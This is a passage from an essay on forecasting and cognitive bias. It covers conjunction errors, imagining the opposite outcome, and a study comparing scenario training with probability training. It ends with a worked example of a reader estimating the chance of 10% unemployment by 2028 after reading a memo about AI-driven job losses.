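A reader can imagine 100 ways the next few years might go and count how many include the story's cause, how many include its outcome, and how many include both. The last number can't be larger than either of the others.

There are two reasons not to expect errors to fall all the way from 65% to 11%. Imagined futures are harder to count than men in a survey. People also kept making the error in the Linda problem despite several attempts to prevent it, perhaps because the problem describes one woman's qualities instead of groups of people. A story about one company may be more like the Linda problem than the survey.

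Counting also makes answers consistent without making them accurate. A reader who gave the scenario 15% and the outcome 10% can fix the contradiction by raising the outcome to 15%, as a persuasive writer might hope.

### Tell the opposite story

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with firm views on the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder. People favoured the study they agreed with even when asked to be fair and unbiased, but asking whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result reduced this bias.

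A reader of a catastrophe story can similarly write a page in which things go well, with as many names, dates and figures as the original. Hirt and Markman's results suggest that the reader should find the page believable, and that one may be enough. Trying to write many can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people to list ways a past event might have turned out differently. Those asked for ten thought the real outcome more inevitable than those asked for two did, apparently because they struggled to think of ten and concluded that there weren't many.

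However many stories there are, the reader then has to bring the credences for all the outcomes back to a total of 100%.

### Two kinds of training

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compared training in scenarios with training in probability. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. In the tournament's first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to one of the two or to no training. All the volunteers forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

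Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, use decision trees and avoid giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to look for similar past cases, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and other common errors.

The researchers scored each forecast by its squared errors (the Brier score), from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table averages the published scores for early, middle and late forecasts in the first year.

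| Forecasters | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Saw other people's forecasts | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Worked in teams | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Averaged over the three rows, errors were about 5% lower with scenario training and 13% lower with probability training than with no training. The difference between the two kinds of training was statistically significant. In *Better forecasting*, Collins puts the gain at about 10% for both kinds over four years, but Mellers and colleagues tested only probability training in the second year.

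Thinking in scenarios doesn't have to make people less accurate. These forecasters learned to check that their probabilities added up, which Tetlock's experts evidently hadn't done, and the tournament scored them on what happened. Someone reading one vivid story has neither safeguard. For a reader with only 45 minutes, though, the trial suggests that studying past cases and averages is a better use of the time.

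### One reader and the 2028 memo

Marta, an invented reader, is about to open the Citrini memo in late February 2026. She has heard that it predicts 10% unemployment in the United States by June 2028, so she first estimates how likely that is. The rate has reached 10% in three periods (1982–83, 2009 and 2020) since monthly records began in 1948. Three times in 78 years is about a 9% chance in any 28 months. Because unemployment is only 4.3% now, she lowers her estimate to 7% and writes it down.

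Then she reads the memo. Her gut now says 20%, and she writes that down too.

Then she imagines 100 versions of the next 28 months. She thinks unemployment reaches 10% the way the memo describes in 15 of them. But pandemics and ordinary financial crashes could still cause it, and they account for her original 7. That makes 22, which is already more than the 20 she gave the outcome from all causes, so she has to change one of her numbers.

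The 7 comes from history, so she examines the 15 more closely. She gives AI a 50% chance of being able to do much of white-collar work by mid-2027. If it can, she thinks there is a 20% chance that employers cut jobs fast enough to matter by June 2028. If they do, she gives a 30% chance that neither the government nor other people's spending makes up for the lost wages. Multiplying these gives 3%. She uses only three stages, and for each one she tries to picture a world in which the earlier ones have already happened. Adding the 3 to the 7 gives about 10%.

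She then writes a page set in June 2028 in which AI makes services cheaper, people spend the savings elsewhere and unemployment never passes 5%. Afterwards she rates all the possibilities again without looking at her earlier answers.

| Highest unemployment by June 2028 | Before reading | After both stories | Scaled to total 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| From 6% to just under 10% | 23% | 28% | 23% |
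| 10% or more | 7% | 12% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 120% | 100% |

Both methods give 10%, but they won't usually agree. If they had given 5% and 15%, she would have had to find out why, and the most likely cause would have been one of her three guesses about the memo.

Last, she checks whether the memo justifies raising her estimate at all. Going from 7% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so she is treating the memo as one and a half times as likely to exist if the crisis is coming as if it isn't. That seems reasonable for someone who hadn't known about the loans to software companies. Her gut figure of 20%, which by her own reckoning was about ten points too high, would have needed a factor of more than three.

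She would have paid $600 for a precaution that would save her $4,000 in such a slump if she had put its probability at 20%, but at 10% she doesn't. The exercise takes her about an hour, which is more than most people will spend on a story they read for pleasure, so she does it only for stories that tempt her to act.
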